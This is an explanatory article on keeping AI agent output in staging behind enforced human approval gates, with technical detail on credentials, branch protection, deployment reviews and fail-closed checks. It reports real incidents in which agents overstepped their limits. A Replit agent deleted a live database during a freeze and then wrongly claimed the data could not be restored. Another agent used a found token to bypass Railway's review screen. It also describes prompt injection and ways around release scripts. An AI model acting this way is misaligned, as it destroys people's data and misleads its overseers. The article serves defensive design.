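# Human review before AI output goes live: staging areas and promotion gates

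## What does it mean to hold AI output back for human approval?

Holding AI output back for human approval means that an AI system works alone and writes its results to a place that customers and other software do not use, where a person inspects them and decides whether to release them. This matters most for AI agents, which are AI models with tools, such as a file editor or a command line, that let them carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. An agent can work for hours with nobody watching, in what is called an unattended run.

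### A night's work on 4,000 product pages

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an employee of an online outdoor clothing shop asks an agent at ten in the evening to rewrite the descriptions on all 4,000 product pages in a friendlier style, then goes home. The agent finishes at about five the next morning. It has rewritten 3,960 pages without a problem, but on the other 40, all for rain jackets, it has changed "water-resistant" to "waterproof", a stronger claim that is false for these jackets.

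Suppose first that the agent can write directly to the shop's website. Customers see each new description as soon as the agent saves it. The first false claim may go up at eleven at night, and by morning some people have bought a jacket because of it, before the employee knows anything is wrong. If the shop kept a copy of the old text, the employee can restore it in minutes, but that doesn't undo the orders.

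Now suppose the agent can write only to a copy of the catalogue. It does the same work and makes the same mistake. At eight the employee opens the copy, compares the old text with the new, and either releases the new descriptions or sends them back. Until she releases them, customers still see yesterday's descriptions, even for the 3,960 products whose descriptions the agent has improved.

In this example, the website is the live system, meaning one that real users, customers or business processes depend on. Engineers call it "production". The copy is a staging area, a separate place where people can inspect output without affecting the live system. A folder of drafts or a separate branch of a program's code can also be a staging area. Promotion moves output from the staging area to the live system. A gate is a rule, enforced by the system, that blocks promotion until a stated condition is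 met. In a human gate, that condition is a person's approval.

A gate has to be enforced by the system. An instruction asking the agent to leave the website alone is not a gate, because the agent could ignore or misread it. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to building software with agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle). In Anthropic's account, a written policy that the agent reads makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a policy that must always hold needs a mechanism that can block the action.

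Blast radius is how much damage a single bad change can do before someone stops it. With direct access, the blast radius of the "waterproof" mistake is 40 live pages and every customer who relied on them before the shop noticed. With a staging area, it is zero until the employee approves the descriptions, and then it depends on how many she approves at once. If she releases all 4,000 with one click, the false claims still go live together, only a few hours later. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, shown line by line, that waits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. If the shop kept its descriptions as text files alongside the website's code, the employee would probably receive the night's work as a pull request.

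### Permission prompts, sandboxes and monitoring

People often confuse a gate with other controls on an agent, but each would have handled the jackets differently.

Many agents can stop in the middle of a task and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the next action, such as running a command or deleting a file. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends letting read-only operations proceed without approval and asking a person about riskier ones, with the strictest approval for things like financial transactions and data deletion. Permission prompts are close to useless for an overnight run because nobody is awake to answer them. AWS advises that an unanswered request should fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation, so the employee would come in to find the job barely begun.

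Staying up would not have helped her much either. She would have judged each action separately, and "waterproof" looks harmless on a single jacket. The pattern is easier to see when all forty substitutions appear next to the old text. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Anthropic describes a move away from prompts for routine work. Instead, an engineer approves a plan, the agent makes its edits without asking about each one, and people review the finished product after a longer session. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its argument that prompts make every parallel run wait for one person seems right.

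Prompts and gates overlap. A prompt attached specifically to the action that publishes is a human gate. Anthropic gives the example of a short script that blocks a production release unless a release authorisation is present. A gate differs from an ordinary prompt less in its mechanism than in what the person reviews, which is a finished piece of work rather than one step towards it.

A sandbox limits what the agent can touch while it works. Anthropic's sample settings for a regulated company let the agent run version-control, build and test commands, block it from reading files of secrets or fetching web pages, and limit its network traffic to two named domains. Restrictions like these could have kept the shop's agent out of the payment system. They would not have prevented the problem with the jackets, because writing product descriptions was the agent's job. A staging area also needs a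 restriction of this kind, since the agent must not be able to write to the live site, but that restriction doesn't affect the quality of the writing.

Monitoring begins after release. Staff or software watch the live system for problems, and someone reverses the change that caused them. In Anthropic's scheme, agents do the watching, and a measurement outside its permitted range triggers a new round of repairs. Monitoring doesn't delay the release, and it can reveal faults that no reviewer would have spotted in advance. But customers encounter the fault first, so in the jacket example the signal might be a complaint from someone who got wet.

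### Where the pattern comes from

Requiring human approval predates AI. The strictest related practice is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In a December 1996 manual, the US Department of Defense required at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule made an exception. Both people had to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task.

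Both requirements remain in the US Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), its instruction on nuclear weapons safety and security. One approved way to store critical components is a vault whose entrances carry two padlocks, with no individual able to open both. That stops a person from acting alone, but it does not make the second person better at spotting mistakes, so the Air Force lists the ability to "promptly detect an incorrect act" as a separate qualification, alongside training and certification. The Air Force also now claims less for the rule. The stated purpose in its earlier instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), was to make sure that a lone individual *cannot* perform an incorrect act. The 2020 text aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. This may be no more than redrafting, but the later wording is closer to what a second person can achieve.

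Banks assign the stages of a transaction to different people. One employee enters a payment and another approves it, which bankers call maker-checker control or the four-eyes principle. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, explained the reasoning in internal control principles issued in September 1998 through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It reported that supervisors who review major banking losses typically find inadequate separation of duties among the main causes, and it warned against letting one person both approve a payment and make it. Its example of an approval rule covers only transactions over certain limits. National rulebooks contain similar provisions. For example, the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* lists cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under the four-eyes principle.

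The checker must also be independent and competent, according to the Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, a wiki entry for risk managers. The shop's employee ordered the rewrite herself and presumably wants it finished, so her independence is doubtful. She is competent to check the rain jackets only if she knows which ones are waterproof.

Programmers have a similar practice, code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Anthropic applies nearly the same separation of roles to agents. An agent may do everything up to release into production but nothing beyond it. A person responsible for that part of the code must approve the pull request, and the agent that wrote the change cannot approve it. Anthropic does not carry over the close reading, arguing that checking each line by hand made sense when people wrote the code but cannot keep up once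 agents write most of it.

These practices all involve a second person. The separate place to work comes from another engineering practice, the staging environment, where developers install a new version of a program and look for bugs before releasing it to production. The data engineering writer vutr, in *How does Netflix ensure the data quality for thousands of Apache Iceberg*, compares this with a data pattern called write-audit-publish. PyCon Lithuania's conference talk *Write-Audit-Publish Pattern in Modern Data Pipelines* (2024) describes how engineers write new data to a staging area, run quality checks on it there, and only then promote it to where its users can see it. Moffatt's *Data Engineering Patterns* credits Michelle Winters's 2017 talk on data quality at Netflix with making the pattern popular.

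Promoting output doesn't require copying it. Redai's *Integrated Audits* describes how this works in Apache Iceberg, a format for large data tables. The job that produces the data saves it as a labeled snapshot, and checks run against that snapshot. If it passes, a change to the table's metadata (its record of which data belong to it) publishes the snapshot. If it fails, the engineers start again, and the table's users never see the bad data. In the shop's case, all 4,000 new descriptions would be stored alongside the old ones overnight, and approval would only switch which set the website displays.

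In write-audit-publish, however, the auditor is usually a program. Netflix's *The Data Canary* (2026), for example, describes how the company validates the data behind its catalogue. One permanent group of servers runs on the current production version of the catalogue while another receives each new version for validation, and the result goes back automatically to the software that prepares the data. A program of this kind can check 4,000 descriptions for a missing price in seconds, but it will not flag the word "waterproof" unless somebody has written a rule about it.

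Human approval of AI output combines the holding area used by engineers with the independent second person used by the military and banks. AI can produce more than that person can check, a problem the older practices mostly avoided. A bank's checker reviews payments that a colleague entered at human speed, but the shop's employee starts her day with seven hours of machine output to review. Anthropic describes the same problem for company security teams, which are sized for the amount of code that humans used to write.

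### Two promises

A company that installs a human gate in effect makes two promises that are easily confused. One is containment, which means that nothing goes live by default, and the other is detection, which means that a person will notice what is wrong. The Air Force uses padlocks for containment. For detection, it requires people who can recognise an incorrect act, and more padlocks would not make up for a team that lacked such people.

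Containment depends on whether the agent has any other route to the live system and on what happens when nobody responds. If both are engineered soundly, containment works even while the reviewer is asleep and for kinds of fault that nobody has imagined. It is useful even if the review is poor. If the agent had accidentally wiped all 4,000 descriptions, the damage would have stayed in the copy, and even a careless reviewer would have noticed it in the morning.

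Detection depends on the reviewer, and the jackets are much harder for her to check than a blank catalogue would be. If she gives the job two hours, she has 1.8 seconds for each description. If she instead reads 50 descriptions at random, there is about a 60% chance that she will see none of the 40 faulty ones. She would then approve the whole set in good faith, and the false claims would go live even though the gate had worked as its builders intended. Time pressure makes this more likely. The Basel Committee observed in 1998 that people who regard controls as an addition to their daily work may skip them when they feel pressed for time.

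Approval records can hide the difference between containment and detection. AWS recommends logging who reviewed each operation, when the request went out and when the answer came back. Such a log is good evidence of containment, because it ties every release to a named person, but weak evidence of detection. If the employee approved 4,000 descriptions ninety seconds after the request, an auditor could conclude that she had not read them, but an approval after two hours would not show that she had looked at the jackets. An engineer can test containment by trying to publish something without approval, but testing detection requires giving reviewers known faults and counting how many they stop.

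## How is a gate built so that the AI cannot publish by itself?

A gate reliably stops an AI agent from publishing without approval only if the agent's account has no right to publish. The agent uses credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to access its account, so a gate begins with the credentials that the shop gives it. If a prompt forbids publishing but the agent still has a working key, a contrary instruction hidden in a supplier's product sheet could lead it to publish anyway. This kind of attack is known as prompt injection. To guard against it, GitHub, which hosts code for software teams, strips hidden characters from the text that users send to its Copilot cloud agent. Such filters remove only the tricks their designers thought of, but an agent without a key to the live system can't publish there even if a hidden instruction gets through.

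### Which account holds which right

In the first section's example, the employee who ordered the rewrite also approved it. A more reliable setup adds a product manager who knows the jackets and a publishing service, a small program whose only function is to move approved text to the website.

| Account | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read the live catalogue, write to its own copy | Write to the live catalogue, the approval records or the gate's settings |
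| Employee | Order the run, comment, ask for changes | Approve a run that she ordered |
| Product manager | Approve or reject one version | Edit the live catalogue directly |
| Publishing service | Move an approved version to the live catalogue | Publish a version that has no approval |
| Administrator | Set up accounts and rules | Publish without approval, if the shop has closed that exception |

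AWS recommends a similar division for one of its approval tools. The approval application holds the credentials that let the work proceed, and the reviewer only answers yes or no inside the application.

The shop can accidentally undo all of this by running the agent under the employee's login, which gives it all her rights. Running the agent on her computer may have the same effect. Anthropic notes that commands run by Claude Code, its coding agent, can by default read most of the machine even from inside a sandbox, including the folders where engineers usually keep keys for servers and cloud accounts. Anthropic's sample settings therefore block those folders by name.

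The approval records need the same protection as the catalogue. Whenever the agent calls a release tool, Anthropic's release script looks up a change ticket that records the release manager's approval. An agent that could edit tickets could approve its own releases, and Anthropic states that the gate depends on the agent being unable to do this.

Anthropic also lists ways around its script. The script runs inside the engineer's session, so an engineer who changes that session's environment can change the script's answer, even to allow a production release. The script also uses the server's name to distinguish test systems from production, and whoever adds a server chooses its name, so one called "deploy-dev" could point at production. Anthropic's remedy is to have the production server check the ticket too. This check is stronger because it covers routes to production that bypass the script.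 In the shop, the equivalent is a live catalogue that accepts changes only from the publishing service.

### Code: branch, pull request, deployment

Suppose the shop keeps its descriptions as text files beside the website's code and gives the job to Copilot cloud agent. When the employee assigns the task, GitHub creates a new branch for it. The agent can push changes only to that branch. It puts its work into a draft pull request, but it cannot mark the pull request as ready for review, approve it, or merge it.

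The website takes its text from the main branch, so that branch needs its own protection. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how, once an administrator requires reviews, a change can enter the branch only through a pull request with a set number of approvals. The shop can also name the product manager as "code owner" of the rain jacket folder. If code-owner review is switched on, nobody can merge a change to those files until he approves it.

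According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the employee who requested the work does not count toward the required number of approvals. Without that rule, one person could have the agent write a change and then approve it as though a colleague had written it. The rule also covers scheduled runs, which GitHub attributes to whoever set up the schedule. But it has an effect only if the repository requires approvals.

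The second approver also no longer has to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a feature that lets administrators count approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer toward the requirement. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. A shop that wants a person to approve its product descriptions has to keep the feature off for those files, because the AI's approval could otherwise satisfy a rule that requires only one.

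Automated tests give the agent another route to the live site. Teams commonly run them with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts when code changes, and those scripts may have access to passwords. If the agent's branch contained an altered script, running the tests could execute the agent's commands with those passwords before anyone had merged the change. GitHub therefore holds back the scripts until a person with write access clicks a button, and it advises reviewers to check changes to the scripts' folder especially carefully. This slows the agent down because it can't learn whether its tests pass until someone approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes the wait, and acknowledged the risk. If the shop uses this setting, the scripts that run on the agent's branch should have no password that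 works on the live website.

Merging does not have to publish the text. Deployment, the last step, copies it from the main branch to the website, and the shop can protect that step separately. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains how. The administrator creates an "environment" for the live website, stores the website's password in it and names up to six people or teams as reviewers. The deployment job can't read the password until one of them approves the job. If a reviewer rejects it, the whole workflow fails. The administrator can also prevent people from approving deployments they started and restrict deployment to protected branches, which excludes the agent's own branch.

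By default, administrators can bypass branch protection and force a deployment, so an agent that obtained an administrator's token could get past both locks unless somebody had switched those exceptions off. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required deployment reviewers are available only for public repositories. A small company with private code would have to pay for the Enterprise plan or keep the website's password in some other approval system.

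### Databases: branch, dry run, merge

Many shops keep product text in a database. The agent can still have a branch there, a version of the data that it edits while customers keep reading the original. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) does this for a lakehouse, a store for large data tables, by building branches from Iceberg's table snapshots. Each branch is a movable pointer to a set of snapshots. The main branch is the live data, and a merge only redirects the pointers.

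*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a run on Bauplan, a data platform with this design. The program reads live data but writes to its own branch, and Bauplan merges the results into main together, only if the whole run succeeds. In the paper's example, a run fails after writing a new version of one table but before writing the second. Bauplan doesn't merge the branch, so downstream systems continue to read the old versions of both tables, which match. The shop might have one table of descriptions and another of search keywords drawn from them. If the agent crashed after updating only the descriptions, customers would still see yesterday's version of both. With direct access to main, the same crash would have left new descriptions with old keywords.

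The snapshots in the write-audit-publish pattern cover one table at a time. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to every table in the store. Agents work on branches, and humans review and publish their changes. The paper reports lessons from production use and presents a preliminary formal model of the design. Several of its authors are affiliated with Bauplan Labs, which built the system.

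A branch alone does not ensure human review. In the run just described, success means only that the program finished, so a run that wrongly labelled 40 jackets "waterproof" would also count as a success. The merge takes one line of code, and in the published example the same software client creates the branch and merges it into main. *Skill Issues* (2026) says that such operations keep unverified AI code out of production, but for the shop this holds only if the agent's key does not have permission to merge into main. The agent should be able to create a branch and write to it, but the product manager should approve the merge and the publishing service should carry it out.

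Before he approves, the product manager needs to know how far the change reaches. A dry run works out which rows a change would affect without making it. This job should affect 4,000 rows and change only the description column. A result of 3,998 would mean that the agent had skipped two products, and a single altered price would be reason to stop. The branch is the safe place for a dry run. Testing a change on the live database by starting it and then cancelling, as engineers sometimes do, requires the write access that the gate exists to withhold.

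Changes to the structure of a database need more care. Suppose the agent decides to add a column to the catalogue for the tone of each description and drop the old notes column. Engineers write such a change as a migration, a script that alters the tables. Dropping the notes column would delete its contents, and reversing the migration would restore only an empty column. So the agent should submit the migration as a pull request, and a separate account should run it after approval, with a fresh backup in place. Anthropic suggests an even earlier control, a rule that stops the agent from editing migration files unless a change ticket exists.

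### Infrastructure: plan, then apply

The agent might also find that its longer descriptions no longer fit in the memory of the shop's search server. Many companies describe their servers, networks and storage in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the real equipment match. Terraform's "plan" step compares the files with what exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy, and its "apply" step makes those changes.

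This makes the gate fairly easy to place. The agent gets credentials that let it read the shop's cloud account but not change anything, which is generally enough to produce a plan. The credentials for applying the plan belong to a separate deployment job, and the shop can keep them in a protected environment like GitHub's, where no job can read them until a reviewer approves. Read-only access matters even during planning, because a configuration can name outside programs that Terraform will run while it plans.

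The reviewer should first look for the word "destroy" in the plan. The agent may have asked only for a larger search server, but with some settings Terraform can't resize a machine in place and has to delete it and build another. The plan would then list one addition and one destruction, and the shop's search might be down for several minutes. The agent's edit to the text file wouldn't show the deletion, only an increase in one number.

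The deployment job must apply the saved plan that the reviewer read. If it calculates a new plan after approval, that plan may differ from the approved one because somebody has changed a server in the meantime. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, so the agent then has to submit a new plan for review.

### Messages and web content: a queue only a person can release

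Suppose the agent also drafts an email that promotes the rain jackets to 12,000 customers. Nobody can recall the email once it is sent, so the draft queue is the last place a person can stop it.

npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code, has a queue of this kind. Its *Staged publishing* describes how a package waits there for a maintainer to inspect and approve it. An automated program can add a package to the queue without a second login check, but the maintainer must pass two-factor authentication to release it. This typically means entering a code from a phone or using a security key as well as a password. npm calls this "proof-of-presence". Automated publishing had lacked it because there was no convenient moment for a person to authenticate. An agent that found the maintainer's password would still be unable to approve its own package without the second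 factor.

The queue alone would not stop a program that could also publish directly. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that maintainers can restrict an automated workflow to staging, and the registry then rejects that workflow's attempts to publish directly. The shop needs the same restriction on its agent's account, for both web pages and email.

Off-the-shelf permissions do not always let an agent save drafts without also letting it publish them. Gmail's permission for managing drafts, for example, also covers sending them. The shop would have to put a small program between the agent and Gmail that holds the Gmail credentials and lets the agent only save drafts. WordPress, the publishing software behind many websites, has a Contributor role that can write posts but cannot publish them. Contributors also can't edit live posts, so the role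 suits new articles better than a rewrite of 4,000 existing pages. For that rewrite, the shop needs a queue that stores each new description next to the live one.

A batch can be published item by item or all at once. npm is introducing a way for maintainers to approve up to 100 package versions with one confirmation. It processes each version separately, and if some fail, the ones already published stay live. With this design, the shop would need 40 batches, and a failure could leave the site with a mixture of old and new descriptions. That is tolerable when the new descriptions are just friendlier in tone. A mixture would be worse for a new returns policy spread over several pages that refer to each other, where the all-or-nothing merge of a database branch would be safer.

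### An approval covers one exact version

Suppose a product manager approves a set of descriptions at 9:10. Five minutes later, the AI agent corrects one page in response to an earlier comment and rewrites six others in the process. If the approval still stands, six descriptions that nobody has read will go live under the manager's name.

OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that code can change after a reviewer approves it, and that an attacker can exploit this by adding dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub can guard against both by recording the changes the reviewer approved and cancelling the approval if they later differ, but administrators have to turn this on. For pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub also offers a looser rule that keeps old approvals as long as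 someone other than the author of the latest change approves it. GitHub recommends the stricter rule to anyone worried about unapproved content being added to an approved request.

A gate needs a way to tell versions apart. A name like "descriptions-final" isn't enough, because the contents can change while the name stays the same. Engineers instead use a hash, a short string calculated from the contents, which in practice changes if anyone alters even one character. When the agent asks Anthropic's release script to release version 4f2c9e1, the script checks for an approved ticket issued for that version and refuses a ticket for any other. Approvals that cover several items also need to be tied to exact versions. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of GitHub's announcements, describes group approvals for npm that cover only the exact packages and versions shown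 on the maintainer's screen.

The live text can change too. Suppose a colleague corrected the washing instructions in one jacket's live description at half past eight. The agent made its copy at ten the night before, so publishing its version would erase the correction, even though the product manager approved that version. GitHub handles this by cancelling approvals when changes to the target branch alter the comparison. The shop's publishing service should likewise store two hashes with each approval, one for the new text and one for the live text that the product manager compared it with, and refuse to publish if either text no longer matches its hash.

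### When nobody answers

If nobody is available to approve a request, the gate has to refuse it. Anthropic has Claude Code, when it runs unattended, deny any action for which a rule requires it to ask a person. In the release example, an unattended run can still send software to the test environment, but only from the main branch, where someone has already approved the merge. A refusal disrupts less work when the agent has a staging area, because it can finish the 4,000 descriptions and leave them there until someone can review them.

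If a reviewer doesn't respond, a company can ask someone else before giving up on the request. In AWS's scheme, a request that expires can go to a second reviewer or a manager. GitHub automatically fails a deployment that nobody approves within 30 days. It also has a separate wait timer, which delays a deployment by anything from a minute to 30 days and then lets it proceed. This gives people time to object, but nobody has to approve, so the timer alone is not a human gate.

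The program that checks for approval can also break. In Anthropic's July 2025 documentation for Claude Code, a checking script blocked an action only if it ended with one particular error code. With any other error code, the action went ahead, so a script that crashed could have let a release through. Newer versions have a setting that blocks the action when the script fails, but for checks that call a web service, Anthropic still lists "continue" as the default. Anthropic's own release gate uses the blocking setting and also refuses any release tool that the script doesn't recognise. The shop's publishing service should likewise refuse to publish whenever it can't reach the approval records.

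To reduce delays, a manager might approve some operations in advance. AWS accepts these standing approvals for routine work as long as each one covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. For example, the shop could let the agent correct spelling on its help pages overnight, but a standing approval for "all text changes" would remove the gate. AWS also wants fixed rules rather than a language model to make the final decision on how much approval an operation needs, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead the model that classifies its requests.

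### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer cannot judge a rewrite from a message that reads only "Rewrite finished. Approve?" AWS asks for the reviewer to see the proposed action, its likely consequences, the data behind it and the agent's reasoning in the same place where they approve or refuse it. It also asks for the main points to be highlighted so that nobody has to read raw logs.

For the shop, the page mainly shows each new description beside the live one, with the changed words marked. The publishing service should produce this comparison from the stored texts. The agent's own summary might read "made the tone friendlier", which would be accurate for nearly all the pages but wouldn't reveal the problem with the jackets. The service can also count words across the whole job. A line showing that "waterproof" now appears on 40 more pages, and "water-resistant" on 40 fewer, would show the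 product manager the fault before he read any descriptions.

The page should also show the results of any automated checks and of the dry run, which confirm that only descriptions changed, next to the comparison. Copilot cloud agent, for instance, scans its code for security faults and leaked passwords before it completes a pull request. Checks should finish before the reviewer can approve, so that the reviewer can take any warnings into account. npm keeps its approve button disabled until its malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The page should also tell the product manager how the shop would restore the old text and how long this would take. A change that can be undone with one click in about a minute calls for less caution than one that can only be undone by restoring last night's backup and losing this morning's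 orders.

### After approval

Approval allows the publishing service to act but does not change the agent's rights. The service checks both hashes and moves the approved text to the live catalogue, perhaps starting with a hundred pages to check for problems. It keeps the old descriptions as a snapshot. The product manager should be able to order a return to that snapshot without a second review, because the old text was live until this morning and more customers will see the fault during any delay.

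Every release should leave an entry in an audit log, a record of who did what and when. The entry needs the reviewer's name, the decision and its time, the name of the person who ordered the work, the agent session that produced it and the hash of the approved version. For Copilot cloud agent, GitHub records part of this in the code's history. It lists the agent as the author of each change and the person who assigned the task as co-author, signs the change so that later tampering would show, and links it to the agent's session log. AWS adds the reviewer's reasons, which the approval application has to collect because the underlying systems don't receive them. The agent must not be able to write to this log, for the same reason it must not be able to write to the approval records.

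The log should include blocked attempts to publish. Such an attempt may be a harmless mistake, or it may be the first sign that the agent is following instructions from outside the shop. Claude Code can export a time-stamped record of each decision to allow or block an action, but Anthropic warns that older versions leave no record when a centrally managed rule blocks one of the agent's direct tool calls. If the shop uses one of those versions, its logs could miss an attempt by the agent to publish on its own.

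## Which failures does a gate contain, and which get through?

A gate contains a failure only if the output has to pass through the gate before it can do harm. It doesn't stop harm the agent does while it is still working, or harm that reaches customers by another route. It also lets through any fault the reviewer approves.

Several well-documented cases show which failures a gate contains and which get through. They became public because something went wrong, so they help explain how failures happen but are little help in estimating how often.

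### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build apps by describing them. Fortune (2025), relying on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

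Lemkin had a rule about approval but no gate, because nothing in the system enforced the rule. According to SaaStr, Replit's users could plan with the agent only in an environment where destructive actions were possible. A separate development database would have contained this failure almost completely, because the agent would have deleted test records instead of the executives' data.

The agent's later messages apologized for a "catastrophic failure" and said it had panicked, but neither the apology nor the explanation is good evidence of why it ran the command. Its output also included a claim that the data could not be restored, which Lemkin then restored by hand. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he knew by then. After an incident like this, somebody has to check the database and the backups directly.

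Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had started automatically separating development and live databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version, a beta in which developers could test changes to a database's structure without touching live data. Replit also promised better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent.

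According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read the live database through a replica, a copy kept for reading, but cannot change it. This prevents the agent from changing the live database directly, as it did in 2025. But the documentation also says that when the user publishes, changes to the structure of the development database are applied to the live one. If the agent has deleted a column of customer phone numbers in development, publishing the app will delete the real phone numbers too. The user still decides whether to publish, so the protection depends on whether the user notices the missing column beforehand.

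A comparable loss followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted them. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, he said that customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

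Railway had something close to a gate. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, Abdelwahab describes a dashboard where users can inspect proposed changes before they take effect. Deletions made there also wait 48 hours, during which the user can cancel them. The agent bypassed the dashboard. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command straight to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. The API carried out the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it.

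Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Railway, it was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deleting the storage volume as a reasonable step. Its token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment. With a narrower token, the mistake might have damaged only a test system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also says the error should have stayed in staging. Railway's review screen worked as designed, but it did not stop the deletion because the agent's token did not require review.

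Railway recovered the data from copies it kept elsewhere. It then changed the API so that deletions through that route also wait 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents this as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Like GitHub's wait timer, the delay is not a human gate, but it would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane was writing about the loss the next day. It would help less with an archive a company opens once a quarter.

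*"The Database Is Destroyed. I Am to Blame"* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes another developer whose database an agent wiped. The agent, Claude Opus 5, had confused the live environment with the test one, and backups saved only part of the data. A staging area offers little protection from this kind of confusion if the same credentials open both environments. If the agent's credentials work only in the test environment, a command it sends to the live one by mistake will fail.

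A less typical loss came to light in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. The backup had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI, and the reports do not describe the agent's job.

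A gate in front of the broadcast would not have helped here, because the unreleased edit was what needed protecting. "Production" means something different in television, and this server seems to have held work in progress. A staging area protects the live system from the agent, but not the work people keep in the staging area. In the clothing shop, the agent should get its own copy of the catalogue and no access to the folder where the marketing team keeps the only draft of next season's campaign.

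### Two disputes at Amazon

In mid-December 2025 a customer-facing AWS service went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times (FT) article that first reported the outage, which cited four people familiar with the matter and put the interruption at 13 hours. Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment. The FT also reported that the tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that no second person had to approve the change, although Amazon normally requires this.

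Amazon rejected the claim that this was an AI failure. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, saying it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no length, so the 13-hour figure comes from the FT's sources.

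The two accounts differ on blame but are fairly compatible on the mechanism. An engineer had a role with more access than intended, and the agent could use that access. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless a user has configured it otherwise. That permission prompt normally goes to the person who started the task, whereas a gate would have put the proposed change in front of somebody else. A second reader would have had a good chance of helping here, because "delete and recreate" in a list of planned changes is much easier to question than a subtle error in a long file.

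Amazon seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it later introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. It is also unclear what the peer approves. If the peer approves only an engineer's access to the live system, an agent using that engineer's login could still delete something without anyone having reviewed the decision. Reviewing the change itself would be a stronger safeguard.

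The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had several outages in early March 2026. One lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to complete purchases. Amazon attributed it to a faulty "software code deployment". The FT's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

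Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its own post, Amazon also called the report of new approval requirements false and said that the FT had corrected some of its initial assertions.

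The public evidence does not settle who was right. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the FT saw two versions of the meeting document, and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had been removed from the later one. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That friction need not include a senior engineer's sign-off, so the report does not contradict Amazon's denial. Some coverage presented the sign-off rule as established fact, although the public evidence does not confirm it.

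In the only incident that Amazon did connect with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was authorized to change the live system and made the change directly, so a gate on the agent's account would not have stopped it. A rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied either. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes might have, but only if the engineer had thought to declare the advice as assistance.

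A company can close this gap by requiring approval for all changes to important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. But the second engineer will catch the error only if they know the wiki is out of date. In its post, Amazon blames its systems for letting one team's error have a wider effect than it should have, which suggests also limiting how far any single change can reach. That limit works even if both engineers believe the wiki.

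### Answers that went straight to customers

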